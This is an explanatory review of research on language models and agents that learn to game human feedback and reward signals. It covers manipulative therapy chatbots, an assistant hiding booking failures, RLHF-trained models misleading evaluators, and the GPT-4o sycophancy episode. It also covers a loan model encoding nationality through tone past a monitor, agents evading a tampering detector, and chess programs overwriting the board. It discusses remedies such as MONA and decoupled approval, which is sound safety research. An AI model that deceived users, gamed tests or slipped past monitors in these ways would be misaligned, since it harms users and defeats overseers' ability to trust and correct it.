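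This is weak evidence of a plan to exploit him, even though it looks like one. The prompt pressed the model to keep giving reasons for each goal, and the reasoning a model writes down may not be what produces its reply. Williams and colleagues suggest that training distorted the reasoning until it justified whatever had earned high ratings, which they compare to motivated reasoning in people.

They call the behaviour *feedback gaming* instead of feedback tampering, because the model mostly exploited judgements its users would have made anyway and did not change their values in a lasting way. The conversations were also short, with one scored exchange in the therapy and political settings and two in the others. They tried training over as many as ten steps, but it was unstable and did not produce noticeably more harm. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about slow influence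 over weeks or months.

### What tests and filters missed

Standard safety tests might not have revealed anything wrong with these models. Williams and colleagues used two tests of *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them when they are wrong, and one of toxic language. Scores often did not change, even when every user in training was gameable. The therapy model trained with 2 percent gameable users scored no differently from the original model. Targeted behaviour is hard to find with general questions because they don't contain the traits that trigger it.

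The tests were insensitive to the behaviour even though it extended beyond the training conversations to sub-environments the models had never seen, and sometimes to other settings. For example, the model trained to give advice on risky actions also made false claims about bookings.

The researchers then tried to prevent the harm by mixing ordinary safety data into every round. This had little effect on the therapy model, even when safety data made up 75 percent of its training examples. But it improved the model's scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a developer who relied on those tests could have concluded the problem was solved.

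Filtering worked somewhat better. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, judged each conversation, and before training the researchers removed the ones it flagged as harmful. They tried giving it a general instruction, a list of principles and a five-point scale of harm. In a fourth version, they kept the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. These filters often reduced harmful behaviour, but none was clearly the best across the settings.

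In the booking setting, filtering stopped the false claims of success, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. If a user asked for a flight, the model might raise doubts about the destination, and the user would have no reason to suspect that the tool had failed. The judge still approved many of these conversations, although the error was visible to it and its instructions listed hiding an error as an example of deception.

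The therapy and political results are stranger, because the judge recognised most of the harmful replies in those settings. Training included only borderline conversations, yet the model still learned to behave harmfully much of the time. Removing the worst examples is therefore not enough if the remaining ones all reinforce the same kind of reply.

### Would real people be misled?

All of these users were simulated, which is an obvious objection to the results. Williams and colleagues reply that repeatedly deploying such models to real people would be very expensive and possibly unethical. They also argue that the results matter as long as a small minority of real users give gameable feedback, which is plausible given how people respond to flattery and to errors they can't see. They acknowledge that some details, such as a booking tool that never works, are unrealistic, but they wanted to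 show that the behaviour can emerge, not estimate how often it would.

For evidence from real people, they point to *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). Wen and colleagues used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. They asked people to judge whether the models' outputs from before and after training were correct. The 35 people who judged answers had three minutes for each, and the 10 students who judged programs had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests.

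The question-answering model trained against one of two reward models. One imitated human judgements of this particular task, and the other came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two replies. After training, people approved more of the outputs in every case, but the outputs were hardly more often correct:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs judged correct |
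|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators made more mistakes after the models were trained, but not because they tried less hard. They spent slightly longer on the programs, 558 seconds against 540 before training, and wrote slightly more tests. The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and argued for wrong answers more consistently. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' tests.

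The programming result is indirect evidence about training on human feedback, because no person judged the programs during training. Evaluators in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available. The model learned to pass this weak automatic check, and its programs then got past people who checked in much the same way.

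The question-answering result has a more serious problem. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 percent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not see the story. If a model can't find the right answer and its reward model can't recognise one, the model can improve its score only by sounding persuasive. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original setup, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98 percent of the time, whatever the question.

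They then supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, and the reward rose with it. They conclude that the flaws in the setup entirely explain the reward hacking in the case they studied, but their own control experiment doesn't quite support this. They defined reward hacking as accuracy falling while the reward rises. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned little but did not show this pattern, so the choice of model or the added reasoning must have mattered too. Their definition is also stricter than that of Wen and colleagues, who required only that approval rise without a matching improvement in correctness.

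Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, retrain the programming model or rerun the task-specific reward. The evaluators in the original study were misled, but by models trained in conditions that a competent developer would try to avoid, so the study is poor evidence of how often normal training has this effect. Micah Carroll, who advised on the critique, also co-led the simulated-user study, which had cited Wen and colleagues in its defence, and that defence is now weaker than it was in 2024.

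The critique accepts that training on human feedback can reward misleading people, and reports that optimising for *user* feedback has already done so in production. A model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will judge it, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general, but it may have a great deal of information about the user it is talking to.

### The GPT-4o update

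In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on April 25 and began to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, covering qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory and added more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier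 and shorter OpenAI post, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

Users' approval also influenced the decision to release the model. OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it went ahead because the other results were good. The thumbs data had rewarded agreeable replies in training, and the trial then favoured releasing the model that gave them.

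The episode is good evidence that ratings can push a widely used chatbot towards flattery. It doesn't isolate their effect, because OpenAI did not publish a comparison with the same update without the thumbs data. OpenAI's account also doesn't mention any sign that the model treated vulnerable users differently or learned to change people so that they would rate it more highly later. Flattery can earn an immediate thumbs up without changing the user's preferences.

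Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, after Florida sued in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the complaints allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users. The states have not yet proved their claims, and even proving that ChatGPT encouraged someone's delusions would not show that training on ratings was the cause.

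Williams and colleagues draw a similar connection more cautiously. They noticed that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm had occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to optimise for user feedback. They say that such training could have produced the behaviour, but companion apps attract lonely users and play emotional roles, which could also explain the pattern.

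### What users reward

The Meta chatbot trained to earn "Love" reactions is the clearest published example of training on live users' approval. Han and colleagues report that its largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where users' feelings are most involved. The model that predicted Love reactions also gave low scores to some justified refusals and was poor at telling factual replies from false ones. As the researchers gave its predictions more weight, the chatbot's helpfulness score fell by 4 percent in the moderate version and 16 percent in the strongest.

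The visible changes were a more cheerful tone and the unnecessary goodbyes. Han and colleagues report no manipulation, but they did not test whether the chatbot treated dependent users differently. They checked its behaviour by reading examples and measuring tone, and they acknowledge that this could miss subtler changes. Only about one message in a thousand receives a love reaction, so a small group of enthusiastic users could strongly influence the reward.

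Anthropic has data on whether people give good ratings to conversations that may harm them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated classifiers to search a sample of 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that might distort a user's beliefs, replace their moral judgement or lead them to act against their values. Among severe cases, potential distortion of the user's beliefs was the most common kind, and it appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

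In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for any of these harms got a larger share of thumbs up than average. In the few cases where the harm seemed to have happened, ratings were still above average if users had adopted false beliefs. They were well below average if users had acted on Claude's advice against their own values, often because the users had sent a message Claude wrote and regretted it. This suggests that users give lower ratings for harm only if they notice it before rating, which users who have come to believe a conspiracy theory have not done.

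Sharma and colleagues can't tell how the same people would have rated a better reply, and people who rate conversations may differ from other users. Still, a model trained directly on these thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would probably get some reward for harmful conversations.

Companies usually train language models with a reward model that predicts which replies people prefer (a *preference model*), not directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited harmful replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to select among them. The selected replies were about as harmful as the average reply. A preference model of this kind might avoid the worst effects of raw ratings, but it would not correct a model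 that already had the problem.

### Where flattery comes from

Other work from 2026 disagrees about how much of a model's flattery comes from human preferences. Sycophancy often increases after preference training, which *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) attributes to a bias in the reward towards agreement. Across several models and datasets, the paper finds that this bias predicts which way behaviour drifts.

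Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, studied three open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. They ran three tests of sycophancy on the copies from before and after preference training. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Most of the sycophancy was already present by the end of the previous stage, in which models learn to imitate example answers.

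The two findings are compatible if the effect depends on what a particular set of preferences rewards. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) found large differences between three preference datasets. It compared how often people preferred the more agreeable of two replies with how often they preferred the less agreeable one. The more agreeable reply led by 10.6 percentage points among paid workers who wrote their own requests, 8.6 among users of Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 in a dataset designed to include diverse values. Some of this preference for agreement is harmless, since a good reply agrees with a user who is right.

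When the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, however, the gap was 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in the diverse dataset. Of the three groups, Arena voters are the most similar to ordinary users rating a chatbot, and they were by far the most likely to reward agreement with such claims.

None of this rules out the ratings as a cause of the GPT-4o episode. Yang and colleagues studied preference datasets, not thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from a model's own users, and their finding that sycophancy starts early can't easily explain why it rose with one update. Training with an automated judge can also produce flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with judges whose instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than the same model trained with judges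 that played those values down.

Memory of a user can make a model agree with that user more, without further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a profile of the user just before a question designed to invite flattery, and inappropriate agreement rose by 7 percentage points. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

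The simulated therapist also used a profile to find gameable users, but the 14 models may not have been targeting anyone. Their inappropriate agreement also rose when they were shown an earlier conversation with a different person, so part of the effect may come from personal conversation in general. To test whether ratings teach a model to exploit what it remembers, a company would have to compare two versions of the same chatbot, one trained on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and one not, and check whether their behavior differs more with its most dependent users.

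## Can training remove the incentive to influence people and reward signals?

Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data only partly corrected the simulated therapist's behaviour. Another approach, which doesn't depend on recognising harm, is to keep the reward but change which consequences of an action count towards it, so that the agent no longer gains by influencing a person or corrupting a score. Designers can compute the reward as if the person had not changed, ask for feedback on actions the agent isn't taking, or credit each step only with its immediate reward and an overseer's opinion of it. All three methods reduced the unwanted behaviour in small experiments, but each relies on an assumption that may not hold for real people.

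### Delicate states

Some parts of the world are better left out of a system's reward. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls a state *delicate* if it is both *subtle*, meaning it is hard to write a reward for, and *manipulable*, meaning deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are an example. Few designers would want to specify which beliefs earn reward, and a system that gains by changing beliefs could do a lot of damage.

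A state can be subtle even when designers know what they want. They can't enforce a penalty for rewriting the reward function, for example, if the agent may erase the penalty as part of the rewrite. The law can also rule out a reward, such as one that encourages a trading program to move a market price.

Leaving users' beliefs out of the reward function isn't enough, because beliefs affect clicks and the reward depends on clicks. Farquhar and colleagues therefore remove the agent's incentive to influence the delicate state, in this case the users' beliefs. This makes the agent safe only if the state is also *stable*, meaning that actions taken for other reasons are unlikely to harm it. They compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure in the right places but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or even uses it as a mallet.

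### Scoring actions as if the person had not changed

A *path-specific objective* scores an action by running a model of the world twice. In the first run, the agent takes a default action $\bar a$, and the modeller records the values that the delicate variables take, $Z_{\bar a}$. In the second run, the agent takes the action *a* that the designers want to score and then follows its policy π, but the modeller holds the delicate variables at the recorded values. The score is the total reward from the second run:

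$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,a,\,Z_{\bar a}}.$$

The agent's choice of *a* cannot change $Z_{\bar a}$, so in this model no path runs from the action through the delicate variables to the reward. The agent therefore has no instrumental control incentive on those variables, according to the graphical test. Scoring plans with the current reward function is a special case of this approach, in which the reward function is the delicate variable and stays at its present value.

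Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to choose the held values. Designers can simulate what would happen under a policy they trust, apply a rule for how the state usually develops, or freeze the state as it is now. Freezing is the easiest, but it treats people as if they would never change their minds.

In their first test, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1. The short route earns 10, but a person blocks it. The agent can clear the path by pushing the person into a river, which earns no reward in itself. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10. If the objective treats the person as still on the path even after a push, the short route earns nothing, so the agent takes the long route and earns 1.

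The agent can still respond to the person's actual position. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the held position becomes "in the river" and the agent takes the short route. Farquhar and colleagues also tried an agent that acts at random a tenth of the time, and so sometimes pushes the person by accident. It earned 1.43 on average. They then rescored all the agents with a penalty of 11 for pushing. The ordinary agent got −1, the agent that sometimes pushed by accident got 0.9, and the one that never pushed got 1.

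An objective that leaves out harmful effects on a person's position also leaves out helpful ones. An agent with this objective would have no reason to pull a person out of a river, even if it could.

### Less drift, but not none

Farquhar and colleagues then used the simulated news service from Krueger's experiments, where readers become more interested in whatever the recommender shows them. They treated readers' interests as delicate, but not their loyalty, because they thought a service could fairly earn loyalty by being good. The outer loop, which copies the best-scoring recommenders, now scored each one as if readers' interests had followed their default course.

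Over 100 runs, all three ways of choosing the default reduced the drift in interests. Accuracy and loyalty hardly changed, and training time rose by less than 15 percent. Context swapping produced less drift at first but more by the end. This was because it eventually made the recommenders more accurate, and accurate recommenders show readers the same topics more often.

Interests in this simulation still drifted under every method. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift, so removing the incentive could prevent only part of the change.

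It is unclear how stable real beliefs are. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people already withstand influences from many directions. But the field experiment on X found a small conservative shift, which counts against this suggestion if the shift was a side effect. Proving that a state is stable is much harder than showing that it is unstable, which can take only one example.

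Side effects can also be systematic, an objection the 2022 paper takes from Armstrong and Gorman. If the content that most interests people with a certain worldview also radicalises them, a recommender with no incentive to radicalise anyone will still move all of them in the same direction.

### Effects that experiments cannot measure

When an action has consequences over several steps, experiments alone usually cannot measure its path-specific score. Suppose a good recommendation makes a reader more loyal. Loyalty brings more clicks, which should count. But a loyal reader also sees more articles, which change the reader's interests, and clicks caused by that change should not count. Scoring the recommendation correctly would require a reader who visits as often as a loyal reader but whose interests developed as if they had never become loyal, and no experiment can produce such a reader.

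Training in a simulation can remove the incentive to influence people and reward signals, because a programmer can run the simulation twice with the same random numbers and combine the results. To do the same on a real platform, designers would need further assumptions about how people change.

A bad estimate of the default still removes the incentive, as long as the estimate does not depend on the agent's action. But the agent then chooses for people who may be quite unlike its real users. Designers also need a correct causal graph and some way to observe beliefs, and they must make a moral decision about which parts of a person are delicate.

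### Asking about a different action

Decoupled approval avoids the need to model hypothetical people. In the method described in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), a supervisor scores an action by its overall consequences, including long-term ones. Because this score, called the *approval*, already reflects these consequences, training can be myopic.

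Approval alone doesn't prevent tampering, because an action that corrupts the feedback also corrupts its own score. The agent could avoid this by describing each action to the supervisor and waiting for a score before acting, but this would be slow. Decoupled approval has a similar effect without the wait. At each step, the agent's policy draws two actions independently. The agent performs one and asks for approval of the other, called the *query*. Training then adjusts only the probability of the query.

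In an invented example, a supervisor gives working a score of 1 and tampering a score of 0, but tampering adds 10 to the next score. An agent that gets feedback on its own actions receives 1 for working and 10 for tampering. A decoupled agent that performs each action half the time is equally likely to be tampering whichever action it asks about, so the corruption adds an average of 5 to both scores. It receives an average of 6 for working and 5 for tampering, so working still scores higher by 1.

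The general proof is short. Let δ be the approval for query *k*, let *c* be the corruption caused by the action performed, and let $\pi_\theta(k \mid s)$ be the probability of choosing *k* in state *s*. The average update to the policy is

$$\mathbb{E}[(\delta + c)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)] = \mathbb{E}[\delta\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)].$$

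The corruption term splits into factors because the agent draws its query and its action independently. The last factor is zero because probabilities sum to 1, so the corruption does not affect the average update. The proof assumes that corruption adds the same amount to the feedback whatever the query.

### Rewards made of blocks

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab, a simulated 3D world that Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) designed for studying tampering. Most simulations deliver rewards through a channel that the agent cannot tamper with. REALab instead stores feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or carry away. Moving one block corrupts only the next reading, while moving the other corrupts every later reading. Kumar and colleagues use such corruption to represent an assistant that distorts what a user reports on one occasion or changes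 the user's preferences more permanently.

In the main task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 each, then opens a door to a large apple worth 10, which ends the episode. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10. The approval results here are for policy-gradient versions:

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
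|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action performed | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary, with rewards the agent cannot touch | 6% | 14.8 |

The ordinary agent went straight to the blocks and ignored the apples. The agent trained on approval of its own actions mostly gathered apples, but it picked up a block if it passed one on its route. With decoupling, the tampering rate fell to that of an agent whose rewards were secure, so it had nothing to gain by moving the blocks. In a Q-learning version, decoupling cut the rate from 26 to 12 percent.

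Most of the improvement came from replacing rewards with approval, but that comparison is unfair to ordinary training because the approval scores came from a network that had already learned the task with secure rewards. The ordinary agent had no such help. The fall from 18 to 6 percent is better evidence for decoupling, because both of those agents learned from the same network's approval scores.

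The tampering detector, a neural network trained on examples, caught every tampering episode by an ordinary agent it had not seen before. But it failed when Uesato and colleagues used it during training to penalise suspected tampering and to end the episode when the suspicion was strong. The agent learned to move each block a little at a time, and in 46 percent of episodes it tampered without being stopped. Decoupled approval worked without any information about what tampering looks like.

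The assumption that corruption affects all feedback equally is doubtful when the feedback comes from people. It might hold for a user who starts rating everything more generously, but a user who gets hooked on games will approve of games in particular. Uesato and colleagues call an action *self-aggrandizing* if it increases the feedback for queries about itself, and they acknowledge that their assumption is too strong for many real settings.

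Bob's conversion is a case of this kind. Suppose that showing him a conspiracy video raises his approval of such videos by 10, but not of anything else, and that the effect lasts for one step. If the agent shows these videos 1 percent of the time, the approval Bob gives when queried about them rises by only 0.1 on average, but if it shows them half the time, his approval rises by 5. Decoupling therefore protects Bob only while the videos are rare, and it would protect him less if the change lasted longer. Uesato and colleagues similarly suggest that their guarantee might still hold if self-aggrandizing actions are unlikely enough at each step.

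The method is also more demanding for supervisors, who have to judge actions the agent did not perform. The agents in these experiments trained for roughly 100 million steps, far more than people could supervise.

### MONA and language models

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, applied myopic training with approval to language models. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It trains each action on the sum of two scores:

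$$r_{\text{MONA}}(s,a) = r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a).$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. Ordinary reinforcement learning also credits an action with later rewards, so it reinforces any step that sets up a later hack. Under MONA, such a step is rewarded only if the overseer rates it highly. The overseer doesn't have to recognise the hack, as long as the hack's first step looks no better than an honest one.

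In causal terms, the agent has no control incentive on later states and rewards. It still has an incentive to control the approval it receives now, so it can gain by misleading the overseer. MONA therefore addresses *multi-step reward hacking*, which requires at least two steps, none of them sufficient alone.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training on three tasks. In the first, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model rated the tests for validity and correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, which made the code easy to write. In ten runs of each method, ordinary training earned more reward, but the models trained with MONA wrote code that did better on separate, high-quality tests.

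In the second task, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the loan using only the rewritten version. The researchers constructed the data so that an applicant's finances predicted the correct answer 70 percent of the time and nationality predicted it every time. After ordinary training, the model made better decisions than it could have from finances alone, even though its rewrites almost never mentioned nationality. It had learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one.

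The researchers checked this by changing the applicants' nationalities and keeping the answers the same. The ordinary model's score fell sharply, while MONA's did not change. MONA's decisions were about as good as they could be without using nationality.

A monitor penalised the model for any mention of nationality, but the penalty does not seem to be why the model hid this information. In one experiment the researchers accidentally rewarded such mentions instead, and the model still hid it. They think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training began.

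The third task is a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block it and score twice. Using the original team's released data, Heath (2026) reports in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* that the agent hacked 91.5 percent of the time after ordinary training. With MONA, it never hacked and did the intended task 99.9 percent of the time. The hacking returned when Farquhar and colleagues let the agent optimise over more steps.

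### What the overseer can foresee

The reason MONA worked on the programming task is less clear. In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan (2025) asked Lindner, a co-author of the MONA paper, why the model didn't write trivial tests anyway, since they were correct. Lindner replied that the rating model probably gave fuller tests higher ratings, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team had not tried rewarding correctness alone, which under MONA would give the model no incentive either to prefer trivial tests or to avoid them. Lindner considers the rating model realistic, because a human overseer would find trivial tests a bit odd.

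Filan also raised an objection based on an argument by the researcher Richard Ngo. Suppose an AI system proposes a new corporate structure, and the overseer correctly predicts large profits but doesn't see that they will come from something shady. By approving the proposal, the overseer rewards the first step of a hack. This depends on partial foresight, because an overseer who didn't predict the profits would not be impressed, and one who saw where they would come from would reject the proposal. Lindner agreed that this could happen but thought it unlikely with a human overseer, who has to imagine how the proposal would lead to the profits.

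In an additional loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's opinion of each rewritten application with the result of having a frozen model make the decision. The agent learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen model to use nationality, and hacking returned. Approval must therefore not depend on what happens after the action. The safest overseer asks only whether a step would help them finish the task themselves, but this restricts the agent to plans the overseer could carry out.

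### Hacks that take one step

MONA cannot stop a hack that scores well immediately, because it still rewards immediate scores. On the programming task, the model sometimes wrote code that listed the expected answer to each test, and the researchers discouraged this with a penalty for long code. Rogero reports that current AI agents also hard-code solutions to the tests that check their work. Flattery and the simulated therapist's harmful advice also score well immediately, so MONA would still reward them if the ratings stayed the same.

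MONA's effect depends on what counts as a step. If each use of a tool is a step, an agent that searches for an answer key and later copies from it has taken at least two steps, and MONA would reward the search only if the overseer approved of it. If a whole coding session is one step, MONA has no effect on hacking within the session. Farquhar and colleagues recommend using the largest step that an overseer can judge accurately. Lindner expects single-step hacks to be easier to detect, because an agent has fewer ways to trick an overseer in one step than in ten.

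Even multi-step hacking remains possible. A myopic agent may take the first step of a hack because that step looks good for other reasons, and then be able to complete the hack. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than training that searches for multi-step hacks.

### The cost of understandable plans

MONA keeps an agent from learning good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand, along with bad ones. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts at first thought it was a mistake, so an agent that needed their approval might never have learned it. Filan, who follows computer Go, is less sure, because strong players took the move seriously once they saw it. He suggests training a Go program on a good amateur's approval and measuring how far it surpasses the amateur.

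The 2025 paper proves that, with perfect training, MONA does at least as well as an expert if the approval equals the reward the expert would expect to earn from then on. The proof doesn't show how much better MONA could do.

In practice the overseer would often be another trained model, which makes mistakes. Heath tested this in the camera grid with two simple classifiers that estimated how likely an action was to lead to the intended behaviour and to hacking, respectively. In the best run, the agent never hacked but did the intended task only 11.9 percent of the time. This is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that usually fails has few chances to hack. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and mostly ran each setting once. The classifiers had also learned to recognise hacking, but MONA is meant for hacks that the overseer can't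 recognise. Heath did not repeat the language-model tasks.

In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because developers could probably still detect and fix reward hacking before it did catastrophic harm. They recommended better monitoring first. That advice looks weaker now that OpenAI has been slow to notice its own models exploiting an internal system.

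## How far did the earlier work predict what language models did?

The case for these remedies depends on the forecast that systems trained on scores and human feedback would learn to interfere with both. Language models have since done some of what the early papers described. A warning counts as a good prediction if it was specific, if events could have contradicted it, and if the evidence doesn't come only from experiments designed to produce the behaviour. By that standard, the early papers were broadly right that human feedback can reward harmful behaviour, though they mostly expected it to need more time than it did. Their forecast about tampering remains largely untested.

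### Making people easier to satisfy

Krueger and colleagues wrote mainly about news recommenders in 2020, but their introduction includes a warning about all training on human feedback. They said a system might improve its performance by altering "human preferences, making them easier to satisfy". They wrote this two years before ChatGPT, but they claimed only that it could happen. They did not specify which systems would do it or how much training those systems would need, so almost no experiment could have refuted the warning.

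The rest of the paper makes the more specific claim that selecting among myopic learners can reveal an incentive that each learner's own training hides. To test this on a chatbot, developers would have to train it with and without such selection and compare how the two versions treat users. Neither the simulated-user experiment nor the GPT-4o episode included that comparison.

Williams and colleagues came closer to testing the general warning, but they chose kinds of conversation where they "expected these concerning effects to occur" and wrote the instructions for the simulated users who rewarded those effects. Their experiment was therefore a demonstration, although the model's existing safety training could have made it fail. They were surprised by how quickly the model learned harmful replies, and the 2020 warning gave no reason to expect such speed.

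A 2021 simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans predicted the targeting of gameable users better than any written warning did. Its recommender learned to polarise partisans and leave centrists alone. The simulated therapist later encouraged harmful habits mainly in users who would reward it. Both systems learned to treat users differently without being instructed to.

In May 2024, Carroll and colleagues made a more specific forecast. They described a therapy chatbot that learns a user's preferences while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and then encourages those patterns. They also suggested that training on human comparisons could teach a language model to win approval through "flattery, authoritativeness, or hiding information". In Williams's experiments later that year, a therapy chatbot encouraged harmful habits and a booking assistant hid its errors.

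Micah Carroll co-led both projects, and Anca Dragan worked on both. They proposed a hypothesis and then tested it on simulated users they had designed, so the result is not independent confirmation. The set-ups also differed, because Charlie's chatbot would maximise a fixed record of his early preferences over a long period, whereas the simulated therapist maximised the rating of a single reply.

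The GPT-4o update is more independent evidence, because OpenAI was trying to improve its product. It supports the part of the 2020 warning about models learning to please the people who rate them. It doesn't support the part about altering preferences, because OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had changed what its users wanted.

### Does tampering grow with capability?

In 2021, Everitt and colleagues wrote that existing reinforcement-learning agents mostly lacked the ability to tamper seriously, and that tampering would probably become more common as agents improved. They gave no rate or date, but researchers could still test the forecast by putting models of different capability in the same environment and checking whether the more capable ones interfere with their reward process more often.

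Most of the evidence from frontier models concerns "gaming" of a reward function, which Everitt and colleagues explicitly excluded from their definition of tampering. Looking up answers and hard-coding the expected outputs of tests therefore don't count as tampering. A rise in such cheating would not confirm their forecast, and cheating doesn't always rise with capability.

Africa and Ting studied tampering, but their two models were about the same size, so the study could not test whether capability affects it. They also gave both models direct control of the reward, whereas models in Anthropic's 2024 study had to find and edit files that defined a reward function. According to Williams and colleagues, the models did this only in very rare cases, after training that the researchers had carefully arranged to lead up to it. A low rate in one study can't show whether the rate rises with capability.

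Some evidence supports the mechanism behind the forecast. In Anthropic's computer-use environments, a newer Anthropic model found some hacks that older ones could not, so greater capability did open up new ways to cheat. The number of public cases is weaker evidence, because companies now train and test far more agents than they did in 2021.

It can also be hard to tell gaming from tampering in software. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* describes an experiment in which researchers at Palisade asked models to beat a strong chess program. OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1 sometimes replaced the opponent with a dummy version or overwrote the board with a winning position. Replacing the opponent is cheating, but it leaves the scoring alone. Overwriting the board is harder to classify. If the board file is evidence of how the game went, the model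 has falsified the scorer's input, like the agent that filled its view with fake diamonds. If the file is the game itself, the score is correct, but the model reached the winning position illegally.

The 2020 paper on hidden incentives contains a better analogy for much of this cheating. Krueger and colleagues point out that a supervised learner has an incentive to fit its predictions to the test set, and that engineers normally hide this incentive by withholding the test set. They meant this as an illustration, not a forecast. But a coding agent that can search a computer for hidden tests may get around that protection, because withholding the tests doesn't remove the incentive.

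Everitt and colleagues also modelled an agent that learns while acting in the environment where its reward is computed. They expected many of their results to carry over to other kinds of training, but left the details for later. Cursor's Composer, which the company kept retraining on users' responses, is close to their model. A system that cheats on an outside benchmark fits the model poorly if the scores are never used in training, no matter how often it cheats.

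### Harm within a single turn

Much of the early work on recommenders treated optimising over long horizons as the danger. Krueger and colleagues wrote that myopic learners have "no incentives to cause distributional shift", because a shift can improve only future performance. Kasirzadeh and Evans studied whole sessions, and Carroll's 2022 simulation found more manipulation in a recommender trained for long-term engagement than in a myopic one. But the simulated therapist learned harmful behaviour from conversations in which only one exchange was scored.

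Williams and colleagues found no extra harm when they trained over longer horizons, but that training was unstable, so the result is not evidence that long horizons are safe. It also does not support the earlier work's emphasis on them.

The order of events partly explains this. In Krueger's tests, an action changes the environment the learner meets at the next step, so a learner that considers only the current step gains nothing from the change. In a chat, the user reads the reply before rating it, so a reply can mislead the user or affect them emotionally and earn a better rating for it within the same step.

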